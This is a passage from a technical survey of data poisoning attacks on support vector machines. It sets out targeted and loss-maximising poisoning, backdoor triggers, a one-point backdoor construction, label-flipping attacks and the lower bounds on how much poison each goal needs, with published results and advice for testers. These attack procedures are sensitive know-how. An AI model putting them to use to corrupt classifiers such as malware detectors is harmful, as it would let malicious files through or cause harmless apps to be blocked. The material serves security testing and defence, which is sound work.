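| Attacks simulated | 1,717 | 1,932 |
| Maximum poison points | 425 | 20 |
| Average poison points | 77 | 7 |
| Success rate | 50% | 6% |
| Performance after poisoning ÷ before | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The average of 77 points is only about 0.1% of Drebin's training set, but it covers only successful attacks. Most failed attacks used all 425 points allowed without changing the target's label, so the typical target needs more poison than the average suggests. Suciu and colleagues suspect that some targets were too far from the boundary, though they leave the cause open.

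The last row gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because accuracy is uninformative when most apps are benign. Drebin's clean F1 was 94%, so a ratio of 0.99 means a fall to about 93%. Suciu and colleagues call this negligible, and an owner who checks only F1 might agree. But if precision and recall were equal to begin with and all the loss came from false negatives, the SVM would miss roughly another 2% of the malware in the test set, so the target may not be the only malicious app that gets through.

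The exploit predictor resisted the attack mainly because the attacker could change only the Twitter features. The other features still distinguished the target from the poisoned vulnerabilities, and there were often too few similar vulnerabilities to poison. Its performance ratio was high mostly because the attacks did very little.

Success also depended heavily on how many features the attacker knew. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of Drebin's features, at most 12% of the attacks succeeded, though many more appeared to succeed on the attacker's substitute classifier. The 50% success rate is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an outsider should expect.

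Suciu and colleagues also checked whether their poison apps would get the benign labels the attack needed. They built real Android apps with the chosen features and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Among poison apps made from apps that VirusTotal still labelled benign, 89% kept that label. This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control the labels, at least when each poison app has only ten borrowed features.

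### Attacking an SVM that learns from a stream

All of these attacks assume that the defender trains the SVM on a complete data set. An SVM can also learn from a stream, updating its parameters as examples arrive. Burkard and Lagesse studied a targeted attack in this setting and say they were the first to do so. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes that attack's goal as making the final classifier misclassify an input chosen in advance.

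Burkard and Lagesse examine how the attack affects the usual metrics for evaluating a model. They argue that the existing literature offered no metric for detecting such attacks in progress, so they propose one and compare it with the metrics already in use.

When training data arrives in a stream, the attacker also has to decide when to send the poison. Suppose a linear SVM without an offset learns by online gradient descent, taking one step of size η for each new example. As long as the target's score is above −1, each copy of the target labelled benign lowers that score by η‖xₜ‖², ignoring the small effect of the penalty on large weights. If η‖xₜ‖² is 0.1 and the target starts at 0.6, seven copies in a row take it to −0.1. Genuine malware that arrives afterwards may push the score back up, so it is better for the attacker to send the copies shortly before the target.

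If the step size shrinks over time, late poison has less effect, and the attacker may have to start earlier. Wang and Chaudhuri compute the effect of each example by following it through every later update, because the final classifier no longer satisfies the optimality conditions used in the offline attack. One of their strategies alters the best consecutive run of examples. Another alters examples at the start of the stream and then spreads further changes evenly through the rest. They tested attacks on overall error, not on one input. They found that learners whose step size shrinks quickly are more vulnerable, and that attackers who take account of the order of the examples do much more damage than those who ignore it.

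### How backdoors differ

Backdoor poisoning can also get one piece of malware past an SVM, but the attacker has to add the trigger to the malware when sending it. Gupta and colleagues treat backdoors as a form of targeted poisoning, whereas Cinà and colleagues put them in a separate category, so an attack called "targeted" in a paper's title may or may not be a backdoor.

A single poison point can serve as both a point-targeted attack and a backdoor. In the two-feature example, the poison point at (0.5, 0.3) makes an input's score equal to its first feature minus 0.3 times its second. The SVM misclassifies the target at (0.5, 2) without any change to the target, so this is a point-targeted attack. A different malicious input at (0.5, 0) still scores 0.5 and is classified correctly. If its author can raise the second feature to 2 before sending it, the score drops to −0.1 and the SVM misclassifies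 it too. The second feature then acts as the backdoor's trigger.

The distinction matters most when the attacker doesn't control the target. Suciu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker can't insert a trigger into that app but can still poison the detector against it. A malware author who controls the file can use either method, and may find a backdoor more useful because they can reuse the trigger. A tester should therefore run the two attacks separately and measure the success of the point-targeted attack on the unmodified target.

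## How many poison points each goal needs

The number of poison points needed depends as much on C, the kernel and the surrounding data as on the attacker's goal, so misclassifying one input may not take fewer points than harming the whole classifier. For an SVM without the offset b, a short calculation gives a minimum for both goals.

### A minimum set by C and the kernel

Let κ² be the largest value of K(x, x) over all allowed inputs. It is 1 for an RBF kernel and the largest squared length of a feature vector for a linear kernel. Suppose the attacker adds k poison points, and retraining changes the SVM's weights from w₀ to w₁.

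1. The term ½‖w‖² makes the clean training objective steeper as w moves away from its best value. At w₁, the slope is at least ‖w₁ − w₀‖.
2. At w₁, the pull of the poison exactly balances that slope. Each poison point pulls with a strength of at most Cκ, so ‖w₁ − w₀‖ ≤ kCκ.
3. The change in any input's score is at most κ times the change in w, which is at most kCκ².

If the target's clean score is a distance m from zero, the attacker therefore needs

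k ≥ m / (Cκ²)

This limit already accounts for how retraining changes the other dual weights. It also applies to a loss-maximising attack, because hinge loss can't change faster than the score. Raising the average validation loss by Δ therefore takes at least Δ/(Cκ²) poison points. An attacker who flips the labels of existing examples may need only half as many, since each flip removes an example's influence in one direction and adds influence in the other.

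With an RBF kernel, copies of the target with the wrong label can come close to this minimum. If m = 1.5 and C = 1, the attacker needs at least two points. Provided the other dual weights stay fixed, each copy subtracts 1 from the target's score, so two copies take it to −0.5. At C = 0.1, each copy subtracts 0.1, so fifteen copies take the score to zero and a sixteenth takes it to −0.1.

Whether the other weights stay fixed depends on the data. Suppose C = 0.1 and the target has 25 malicious neighbours, each with a kernel similarity of 0.6 to the target and 0.36 to each other neighbour, and all other examples are too far away to matter. Each neighbour scores 0.1 × (1 + 24 × 0.36) = 0.964, which is inside the margin, so it already has the maximum weight. The target scores 25 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.5. Adding the poison can't increase the neighbours' weights, so sixteen copies are enough to flip the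 label.

At C = 1, eight malicious neighbours give the target almost the same clean score, 1.51, if each has a similarity of 0.378 to the target and 0.143 to each of the others. But their weights are only 0.5, and retraining raises those weights as the attacker adds copies. The target's label therefore doesn't change until the attacker has added four copies, twice the minimum.

The bound fails if the SVM has an offset b that training doesn't penalise. For example, suppose an SVM is trained with C = 0.5 on five malicious and five benign examples, so far apart that the kernel values between them are negligible. Any b between −0.5 and 0.5 is optimal. At the midpoint, b = 0, the malicious examples score 0.5 and the benign ones −0.5. If the attacker adds one point labelled malicious, far from all the others, b rises to 0.58. Each benign score rises by the same amount, which exceeds the bound kCκ²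 = 0.5, and every benign example becomes a false positive with a score of 0.08. If training penalises b in the same way as the other weights, the bound holds again with κ² increased by 1.

### When the need is a count and when it is a share

The bound doesn't depend on the training set size, n, so if the defender keeps C fixed as the data grow, the minimum number of poison points for a given score stays the same. Sixteen poison points are 1.6% of 1,000 clean examples but 0.016% of 100,000. The number actually needed may still grow, because more genuine examples near the target can counteract the poison.

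Many implementations instead minimise the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², which is the same as setting C = 1/(λn). The minimum number of poison points is then mλn/κ², a fixed share of the training set. With an RBF kernel, λ = 0.01 and m = 1.5, that share is 1.5%, or 15 points for 1,000 examples and 1,500 for 100,000. These figures ignore the slight drop in C caused by adding the poison. To extrapolate from a small experiment, a tester therefore has to know how the defender will set C on the full data.

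Lowering C protects the target only up to a point, because the target's clean score falls too. Once C is so low that every training example has the maximum weight, that score is the target's total similarity to malicious examples minus its total similarity to benign ones, all multiplied by C. The minimum number of poison points depends on the score divided by C, so lowering C further doesn't change it.

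### One input compared with many

With a narrow RBF kernel and no offset, each poison point directly affects only a small area. Suppose 100 malicious inputs lie far apart, each with a clean score of 0.9, and C = 1. One mislabelled copy of an input may be enough to flip its classification, but flipping all 100 takes about 100 copies. The number of poison points needed for widespread damage is therefore roughly proportional to the number of separate places the attacker wants to affect.

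With a linear kernel, one shift of the boundary can misclassify a whole class. In the six-point example, two poison points labelled malicious were enough to make the SVM flag every benign input. An attack that misclassifies a whole class also misclassifies every point in it, so misclassifying one chosen point takes no more poison points if the attacker doesn't mind other errors. It may not take fewer, and an attacker who wants to avoid other errors may need more.

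A fair comparison also needs a target for the loss-maximising attack, such as a 10% error rate, because a single poison point may be enough to raise the total hinge loss slightly.

### Steering the SVM to a chosen classifier

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to count the poison points needed for either goal. The attacker first chooses a target classifier, then looks for poison points that make the SVM learn it. They choose a classifier with a high error rate if they want to raise overall error, but to misclassify one chosen point they can pick one that gets that point wrong and does well on the other data.

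The attack repeats three steps:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the allowed point whose hinge loss under the current SVM exceeds its loss under the chosen classifier by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison, and stop when this largest difference is small enough.

For a linear SVM, standard solvers can find the best point in step 2 exactly. Suya and colleagues prove that the trained SVM approaches the chosen classifier as the attack adds points, if some training set could produce that classifier. The attacker doesn't have to fix the number of poison points in advance.

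They also derive a lower bound on the number of points. Training will select the chosen classifier only if no rival has a lower objective on the clean and poison data together. Let J be the training objective on the clean data, w* the chosen classifier and w any rival. If D is the largest amount by which the loss of any allowed point under w can exceed its loss under w*, then for a fixed C

k ≥ [J(w*) − J(w)] / (C · D)

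The numerator is the rival's advantage on the clean data, and C · D is the most of it that one poison point can cancel. Any rival gives a valid bound, so the tester tries several and keeps the highest. In the six-point example with features limited to between −4 and 4, w* is the classifier that flags everything and w is the clean SVM. The advantage is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and D is 5, so the attacker needs at least 1.1 points, which means the two-point attack was the smallest possible.

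The table gives the published numbers of poison points for linear SVMs. For the Adult census data, the goal was to make the SVM classify all members of one low-income group as high earners. For the two image data sets, the goal was to raise the overall test error. The percentages are relative to the number of clean training examples.

| Data set and goal | Clean examples | Poison points used | Lower bound |
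|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, three groups attacked separately | 15,682 | 1,866–2,163 (12–14%) | 1,667–1,863 |
| MNIST 1 v 7, about 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 (13%) | 874 |
| MNIST 1 v 7, about 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1 v 7, about 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 |
| Dogfish, about 10% error | 1,800 | 32 (1.8%) | 15 |
| Dogfish, about 20% error | 1,800 | 89 (4.9%) | 45 |
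| Dogfish, about 30% error | 1,800 | 169 (9.4%) | 83 |

Raising the overall error on Dogfish to about 30% took a smaller share of poison than attacking one group in Adult. The data sets differ in too many ways to compare the goals cleanly, but the figures show that a narrower goal doesn't necessarily need less poison.

These lower bounds apply to the classifier that the poison produced, and the attacker may reach the same goal through a different one. On MNIST, Suya and colleagues replaced a chosen classifier that had an 11.2% error rate with one that had an 11.1% error rate and a lower loss on the clean data. The number of poison points fell from 5,810 to 2,432, below the bound of 3,850 in the table.

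An attack can also reach its goal long before the SVM closely matches the chosen classifier. For one Adult group, 60% of the listed poison points, or about 1,260, were enough to cut the SVM's accuracy on the group from 100% to 0.7%, while the lower bound for the final classifier is 1,831. Neither column therefore gives a number of points below which the SVM is safe.

The method is also a strong loss-maximising attack. With poison equal to 5% of the clean MNIST data, it raised the test error from 1.1% to 3.8%, compared with 3.0% for the min-max attack and 1.3% for the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues. With 30% poison, the error rates were 15.7%, 7.1% and 3.2%, in the same order. The gradient attack was so slow on 13,007 images that Suya and colleagues added 100 copies of each point it produced instead of computing new ones, which may have weakened the attack.

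### Why some groups are cheaper to attack

An attack on a group of similar inputs, called a subpopulation attack, falls between the two goals. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) used the steering attack to find out why some groups need much less poison than others. They generated 1,430 artificial data sets with two features, divided each into 16 clusters and took the negative examples in each cluster as a group. An attack succeeded if a linear SVM misclassified at least half of the group. They excluded groups of which the clean SVM already misclassified at least half, which left 12,317 to attack.

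Most groups took little poison to attack when the two classes overlapped. In one such data set, the hardest to attack of the four groups shown needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. When the classes were well separated, the amount needed varied far more, from just over 5% to just under 36% among four groups in one data set. Two of those groups were about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean SVM classified both perfectly, yet one needed about half as much poison as the other.

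Rose and colleagues compared the cost with four properties of each group:

- the clean SVM's accuracy on the group
- the clean SVM's loss on the group
- the size of the group
- the extra loss on the clean training data under a classifier that misclassifies at least half of the group, compared with the clean SVM

Only the last of these correlated strongly with the number of poison points needed. An attack tends to need fewer if the boundary can move past the group without disturbing many other examples. A group near the boundary can still require many if it sits among other examples that the SVM classifies confidently. So when the clean score is small, the bound based on m allows an attack with few poison points but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

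The result also held on the Adult dataset, where Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups defined by attributes such as education and type of work. Some of the correlation is expected, because the extra loss is almost the same as the numerator of the lower bound for the steering attack. The extra loss is still a practical measure, because a tester can estimate it before computing any poison, by training a few classifiers that misclassify the inputs of interest and checking how much worse they fit the clean data.

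The number of poison points needed also depends on which classifier the attack steers the SVM towards. For one group, the attack needed 87 points when the target classifier had low clean loss and 647 when it had higher clean loss. A poor choice of target could therefore make an SVM look more than seven times as hard to attack as it is.

### What the best possible learner could withstand

An attack on an SVM may need very few poison points because the SVM's training method is fragile, or because no method could resist the attack better on the same data. In principle, learning theory can help distinguish between these explanations.

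The classical result is Michael Kearns and Ming Li's 1993 bound for malicious noise, where an attacker controls a share η of the training examples but doesn't know which input the classifier will face. Suppose two possible rules differ only in a region that contains a share q of all inputs. The attacker can add contradictory examples there until the data look the same under both rules, which requires η = (1 − η)q. No learner can then guarantee an error below q = η/(1 − η), or about 1% when η is 1%. If a perfect rule exists, a learner with enough data can roughly match this bound by choosing the rule with the fewest training errors.

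*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the target before choosing which training examples to replace. The paper measures error as the share of inputs that the attacker could get misclassified if each one were the target in turn. It proves that, when a perfect rule exists, the lowest error a learner can achieve is proportional to dη. η is the fraction of training examples the attacker can replace, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an offset, d is the number of features plus one.

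The factor d arises because an attacker who knows the target can concentrate the budget on it. If the data contain d unrelated groups of inputs, each making up a share of about η, this attacker can replace nearly all the training examples from the target's group. Every group is therefore vulnerable, and together they make up dη of the inputs. An attacker who has to use the same poison for every input can do this to only one group.

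A learner can reach this rate by splitting the training set into about 7ηn blocks, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote. The ηn poison points can then affect at most about a seventh of the classifiers. Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that returns a single linear classifier with an error of at most a constant times d³η, but neither this method nor the majority vote is ordinary SVM training.

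When no perfect rule exists, deterministic methods such as ordinary SVM training can do much worse. Suppose all inputs look alike and their labels are set by fair coin tosses. Among 10,000 examples, the majority label will usually lead by less than 300, so an attacker who can alter about 150 examples, or 1.5%, can nearly always choose the majority label. If the learner predicts that label and the attacker knows the target's true label, the learner will be wrong almost every time instead of half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally that, for every deterministic learner, there is a data distribution on which a small poisoning budget raises the learner's error to roughly twice that of the best available rule.

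Randomising the learner limits this damage. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest achievable increase over the best rule's error is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner picks a classifier at random, favouring those with fewer training errors, so changing a few examples only slightly changes each classifier's chance of being picked. A variant works even if the attacker can see the random choices in advance.

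These theorems give little numerical guidance for a particular SVM because they concern the worst data distribution and their constants are loose. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels, d is 785, so dη is almost 0.8 even when η is 0.1%.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a limit for individual targets. If the most efficient learner needs at least n₀ clean examples to classify a target reliably, no method trained on N examples can withstand more than N/n₀ poison points, up to a constant factor. If a target takes 50 examples to learn and the training set has 10,000, the limit is on the order of 200. With 200 poison points in the training set, a random sample of 50 would usually contain at least one, so it couldn't be relied on to provide enough clean data.

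Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simple problems. In one, the learner has to memorise unrelated labels for M distinct inputs. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to M before it is likely to have seen the target input. In a training set of size N, the target appears about N/M times, and the attacker only has to tamper with those copies. They also prove the conjecture for Gaussian classes with equal spread in every direction. The attacker in the conjecture can remove and insert examples, and knows the distribution of the clean data.

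If the conjecture is right, it limits how many poison points any method can tolerate. Defeating a particular SVM takes at least m/(Cκ²) poison points. The conjectured limit grows with the training set, but m/(Cκ²) doesn't when C is fixed, so on a large data set such an SVM could tolerate far fewer poison points than the best possible method.

The owner cannot use either result to estimate overall damage by adding up vulnerable targets. Suya and colleagues (2023) point out that different test inputs may require different poison, and there may be no single poison set that affects them all. Counting every potential victim as a victim of the same attack would therefore overstate the danger from a loss-maximising attacker.

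### When one point is enough

With a linear kernel and no limit on feature values, the minimum can fall below one. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poison point can then be enough for a backdoor.

Their result for linear SVMs assumes that there is no offset and that every clean input has a length of at most R. The attacker doesn't need to see any training examples, but must know R, C, the number of examples n, the training method and a limit B on the size of the SVM's scores. The attacker draws a random direction, places one point at distance r from the origin in that direction, and gives it the label they want the SVM to assign. In a space with many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean example. If τ bounds the cosine of the angle between that direction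 and each example, the proof requires

r > ½ ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) )

This makes the poison strong enough to outweigh all n clean examples, even if they all pull the other way. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels, τ = 0.15 holds for all of them with a probability of about 97%. The poison point must then be more than 150 times as long as the longest clean example.

A much smaller length is enough if the attacker knows a direction in which every clean point is zero, such as a pixel that is always black. The length then only has to exceed 1/√C, so just over 1 is enough when C = 1. The poisoned SVM gives exactly the same scores as the clean one to all inputs that are zero in that direction.

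The poison has no effect until test time, when the attacker adds B times the poison point to the input they want misclassified. Training has given the poison point a score of at least 1 in favour of the attacker's label, so the addition moves the input's score by at least B towards that label, enough to overcome any clean score. If r is 150R, this change is 150B times as long as the longest clean input. The proof therefore doesn't show that one poison point is enough for a point-targeted attack.

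Shorter poison points worked in experiments. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear classifiers and neural networks on several standard data sets, and one poison point was enough to make the classifiers give every modified test input the attacker's label. Accuracy on unmodified inputs fell only modestly, if at all. On Spambase, a spam data set, neither the poison point nor the change added at test time was longer than the longest clean example. On the CIFAR-10 images, the poison point was also no longer than the longest clean image, but the change was about four times as long as that image.

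Peinemann and colleagues deliberately leave out whether a defender could detect the poison. A defender could easily reject a point 150 times as long as any genuine example by setting a simple limit on length. The shorter points that worked in the experiments would pass such a limit, but a defender might still detect them by their unusual direction.

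## Measuring how often each attack succeeds

An attack on one chosen point succeeds if the SVM misclassifies that point, but a loss-maximising attack can raise the error by a little or a lot, so the tester has to decide how much extra error counts as success. Suppose that a loss-maximising attack adds at least 5 percentage points of error on 40 of 50 training sets, and at least 10 points on 15 of them. Its success rate is 80% with a 5-point threshold and 30% with a 10-point threshold. The tester should choose the threshold before running the attack, ideally at the level where the owner would have to withdraw the SVM. Publishing the increase for each of the 50 training sets lets readers apply their own threshold.

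Measuring success on a single target requires no threshold, but the success rate depends on which targets the tester includes. If an input already has the desired label before poisoning, an attack that does nothing would count as a success. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and desired label from one analysis for this reason.

### A fair trial

To compare the two attacks, the tester should run both against the same clean SVM. In terms of the framework of Biggio and colleagues, a fair trial changes only the attacker's goal:

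1. Draw a training set at random from a larger pool of clean data, and keep separate data for the attacker's validation set and for the final test.
2. Train the clean SVM, then draw targets at random from the inputs it classifies correctly, with as many malicious as benign ones.
3. Give both attackers the same budget, knowledge, feature limits, control over labels and number of restarts.
4. Run the loss-maximising attack once and the point-targeted attack once for each target, retraining the SVM in full each time.
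5. Record the hinge loss, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the label of every target.
6. Repeat all of this on new training sets and at several budgets.

Step 5 scores both attacks on both measures, showing how many of the chosen targets the loss-maximising poison happens to flip and how much overall damage each point-targeted attack does. A control run with randomly chosen poison is also worth including, because some targets lie so close to the boundary that almost any change to the training data flips them.

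Testing an attack on new training sets matters more for an SVM than for a neural network. Xu and colleagues repeated their trials with different random starting weights. An SVM trained to its exact optimum has no such randomness, so repeating an attack on the same data gives the same result. Measuring how much the result depends on the data requires new samples, and in the 2012 digit experiments the result depended heavily on the data.

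Small trials give wide confidence intervals. If 12 of 20 targets receive the desired label, the success rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 120 of 200, it runs from 53% to 67%. No successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. These figures assume independent attempts. If a tester attacks 100 targets on eight training sets each, and every target either always receives the desired label or never does, the 800 attempts contain no more information than 100. Resampling whole targets and whole training sets gives an interval that better accounts for this dependence.

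To compare two SVMs or two attacks, the tester can count the training sets on which one does worse than the other. Demontis and colleagues do this with ten random splits and a binomial test. If nine of the ten splits differ in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 0.02, but with eight it is 0.11, so ten splits can confirm only a very consistent difference.

### Counting the label flips

Gupta and colleagues measure a target's robustness r, the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants. This equals the smallest number of errors that a linear classifier can make on the original training labels while giving the target that label. The attacker flips exactly the labels that this classifier gets wrong. This attacker knows that the defender will train a linear classifier, but not which loss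 function or training method.

Because finding r is NP-complete, every known method can take impractically long on large data sets. The proof turns a classic hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Each node becomes a benign training example with a 1 in its own feature. Each link becomes a malicious example with a 1 in the features of its two nodes and in an extra feature shared by all links. The target has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled benign.

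Without an offset, the extra feature then needs a negative weight, so a link can keep a positive score only if one of its nodes has a positive weight. The attacker has to flip that node's label to malicious. Flipping the link's label instead never reduces the number of flips needed. The minimum number of flips therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle of three nodes.

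The printed proof allows an offset, which leaves a gap in the argument. With a weight of 9 on every feature and an offset of −10, the classifier fits all the clean labels and classifies the target as benign without any flips. The theorem still holds, because the gap can be closed by adding more all-zero malicious examples than there are nodes, which rules out a negative offset.

Since r itself is out of reach for large data sets, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they write the problem as an integer program:

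minimise Σᵢ δᵢ over w, b and δᵢ ∈ {0, 1}
subject to y′(w·xₜ + b) ≥ ε and yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ ≥ ε for every training example i

Here y′ is the desired label, ε is a tiny positive number and M is a large one. Setting δᵢ to 1 flips label i by switching off its constraint, and a further constraint ensures that the classifier gets example i wrong. Solving this for the full training set takes too long, so they split the set at random into small parts, solve each part separately and add up the answers. The sum can't exceed r, because the best classifier for the whole set makes at least as many errors on each part as that part's best classifier.

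The drawback is that the bound is weak. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part that has no more examples than features, so such a part usually adds nothing to the sum. The average lower bound was below 1 on 11 of the 15 data sets. On the census data, the bound was zero for at least half of the test points but above 500 for 5% of them, so it can still be informative for particular inputs.

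To find an upper bound on r, Gupta and colleagues add copies of the target with the desired label to the training data, then train a linear classifier on the result. The number of copies is one more than the number of original training examples. If the classifier gives the target the desired label, the number of errors it makes on the original data is an upper bound on r. The copies are used only to train this classifier and aren't part of the poison. The researchers train ten such classifiers and keep the lowest error count, which takes under two minutes per target on average.

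They compare this with IP-Relabel, a method from *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023). IP-Relabel uses influence functions to estimate how much flipping each label would change the target's predicted probability. It then adds up these estimates, largest first, until the combined change would push the prediction across the decision threshold. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' attack, it requires knowledge of the model and its loss function, and it sometimes finds no suitable set of labels.

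The table shows results averaged over all test points, sorted by the upper bound as a share of the training labels. "Success" is the proportion of targets that received the desired label after the flips and retraining. BoW (bag-of-words) features are based on the words in a text, and BERT features come from a neural language model.

| Data set | Training labels | Upper bound on flips | Success | IP-Relabel: set found | IP-Relabel: flips when found | IP-Relabel: success |
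|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (4 v 0) | 1,404 | 10.8 (0.8%) | 0.17 | 8% | 227 | 0.04 |
| Letters (D v O) | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 0.55 | 66% | 168 | 0.34 |
| Essays, BERT | 11,678 | 351 (3.0%) | 0.22 | 76% | 1,245 | 0.39 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 0.33 | 19% | 7,013 | 0.07 |
| Essays, BoW | 11,678 | 496 (4.2%) | 0.21 | 88% | 1,665 | 0.50 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 9,632 | 891 (9.3%) | 0.54 | 96% | 593 | 0.49 |
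| Hate speech, BoW | 9,632 | 1,072 (11.1%) | 0.61 | 97% | 373 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover v shirt) | 10,800 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 0.98 | 93% | 274 | 0.45 |
| SST film reviews, BERT | 6,920 | 1,142 (16.5%) | 0.97 | 97% | 248 | 0.52 |
| Emo, BoW | 9,025 | 1,559 (17.3%) | 0.99 | 99% | 167 | 0.52 |
| Emo, BERT | 11,678 | 2,153 (18.4%) | 0.97 | 77% | 232 | 0.40 |
| Tweets, BERT | 18,000 | 3,795 (21.1%) | 0.99 | 100% | 344 | 0.55 |
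| Tweets, BoW | 18,000 | 4,256 (23.6%) | 1.00 | 99% | 216 | 0.54 |
| SST film reviews, BoW | 6,920 | 1,758 (25.4%) | 0.99 | 100% | 67 | 0.61 |
| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 (31.7%) | 0.93 | 60% | 42 | 0.46 |

### Why a small count can go with a low success rate

On the digits, the attack worked only 17% of the time, even though flipping about 11 labels was enough in principle. The flips guarantee that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will select it. The six-point example, in which the malicious examples start at 1, shows the same problem. If a malicious target is at 0.5, any boundary between 0.5 and 1 fits all six labels and classifies the target as benign, so r is zero. But the SVM puts the boundary at 0 and classifies the target correctly, so an attacker who relied on r would flip no labels and fail.

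A soft-margin SVM can leave a handful of flipped examples on the wrong side of the boundary and incur a penalty for each. It can't do this as easily with a quarter of the training set, which probably explains why the success rate was at least 0.93 on every data set where the upper bound exceeded 12% of the labels.

A large count doesn't mean a target is safe either. If the training data contain 100 pairs of identical inputs with opposite labels, every classifier gets at least 100 examples wrong, so r is at least 100 for every target, even one that already has the desired label. Something similar seems to have happened with the film reviews. With bag-of-words features, the upper bound averaged 1,758 flips with a standard deviation of only 24, so most of the count probably reflects errors that any linear classifier would make, whatever the target. On the same data, IP-Relabel changed the label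 of 61% of the targets with an average of 67 flips. Neither r nor its lower bound gives a number of flips that an SVM is sure to withstand, because an SVM doesn't have to fit every label.

Gupta and colleagues also tried flipping more labels than the upper bound. On the census data, flipping two or four times as many sharply reduced overall accuracy but didn't make the desired classification more frequent. This held for each combination of three loss functions, including hinge loss. Extra poison can therefore turn an attack on one chosen point into a crude loss-maximising one. But they chose the additional labels at random, so a careful attacker might still gain from a larger budget.

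Their attack had a higher success rate than IP-Relabel on 13 of the 15 data sets (the paper's text counts 12). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the budgets differ so much. On ten data sets, IP-Relabel used fewer flips whenever it found a set of labels to flip, sometimes by a factor of more than 20. Either attack could do better at equal budgets.

IP-Relabel is also less reliable than Yang and colleagues claim in their summary, where they write that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction. In their tests on logistic regression, the method found a set of points to relabel for 61% to 100% of test points, depending on the data, and retraining with the new labels changed 39% to 87% of all predictions. This is probably because the method adds up estimates for single labels, and the effects of poison points aren't additive. A tester should retrain the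 model before counting any proposed set as a success.

### Attackers without the training data or the model

An attacker who lacks the defender's data can collect similar data, train a surrogate classifier and compute the poison against that. Demontis and colleagues tested how well loss-maximising attacks transfer from the surrogate to the real classifier. They show that, for small movements of a poison point, the attacker achieves a fraction of the loss increase that a fully informed attacker would, and that this fraction is roughly the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the real classifier's. If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, the attacker gets about half the increase. A tester has both classifiers and can compute this angle without running the attack.

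The experiments used 500 training images of the digits 8 and 9, ten random splits and up to 125 poison points. The attackers trained linear and RBF SVMs, among other surrogates, with strong or weak regularisation. The best surrogates were generally regularised about as strongly as the classifier under attack, which for an SVM means a similar C. Knowing roughly what C the defender uses may therefore help the attacker. On a smaller set of face images, though, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did about equally well.

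Poison computed against a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poison computed against the real classifier. This can happen because gradient ascent stops at local maxima, and a smoother surrogate may lead it to a higher one. A full-knowledge test isn't necessarily the worst case, so the tester should also compute poison against a few surrogates and keep the most damaging result.

Xu and colleagues note that targeted attacks on neural networks become much weaker when the attacker has to use a surrogate, and StingRay succeeded far less often on Drebin when the attacker knew only some of the features. These findings point against the view of Demontis and colleagues, who expect point-targeted attacks to transfer more easily because changing a few predictions is a more modest goal.

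The difference in kind between the two goals may explain this. If the poison has only 60% of its intended effect, a loss-maximising attack meant to raise the average loss by 0.8 still raises it by 0.48. A point-targeted attack meant to lower a target's score from 0.5 to −0.3 lowers it only to 0.02, and fails because the score is still positive. An attacker with imperfect knowledge can aim for a larger change, but this takes more poison and may cause more errors elsewhere.

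### Targets that sometimes fail without an attack

Some inputs get the wrong label by bad luck, when the training sample happens to be unfavourable. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that an attacker can turn a small chance of such a failure into near certainty. Let p be the chance that an SVM trained on n random clean examples misclassifies the target. By replacing at most

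√(n · ln(1/(pq)))

training examples with other correctly labelled ones, the attacker can raise that chance to at least 1 − q. With n = 10,000 and both p and q at 1%, the budget is about 304 examples, or 3% of the training set. With a million examples, it is about 3,035, or only 0.3%.

The proof treats the whole training set as a single random draw. A share p of all possible training sets is bad, meaning that it leads to the wrong label. When a set consists of many independent examples, n in total, almost every set differs from some bad set in only about √n examples. The attacker finds a bad set close to the actual one and replaces the examples that differ. This works for any deterministic learner, including an SVM trained to its exact optimum.

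The same theorem covers loss-maximising attacks if we set an error threshold and let p be the chance that clean training produces an SVM whose error exceeds it. While p might well be 1% for misclassifying one borderline input, it may be so small for a large rise in overall error that the theorem has little practical value. If p were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the budget for 10,000 examples would be about 3,170, nearly a third of the data.

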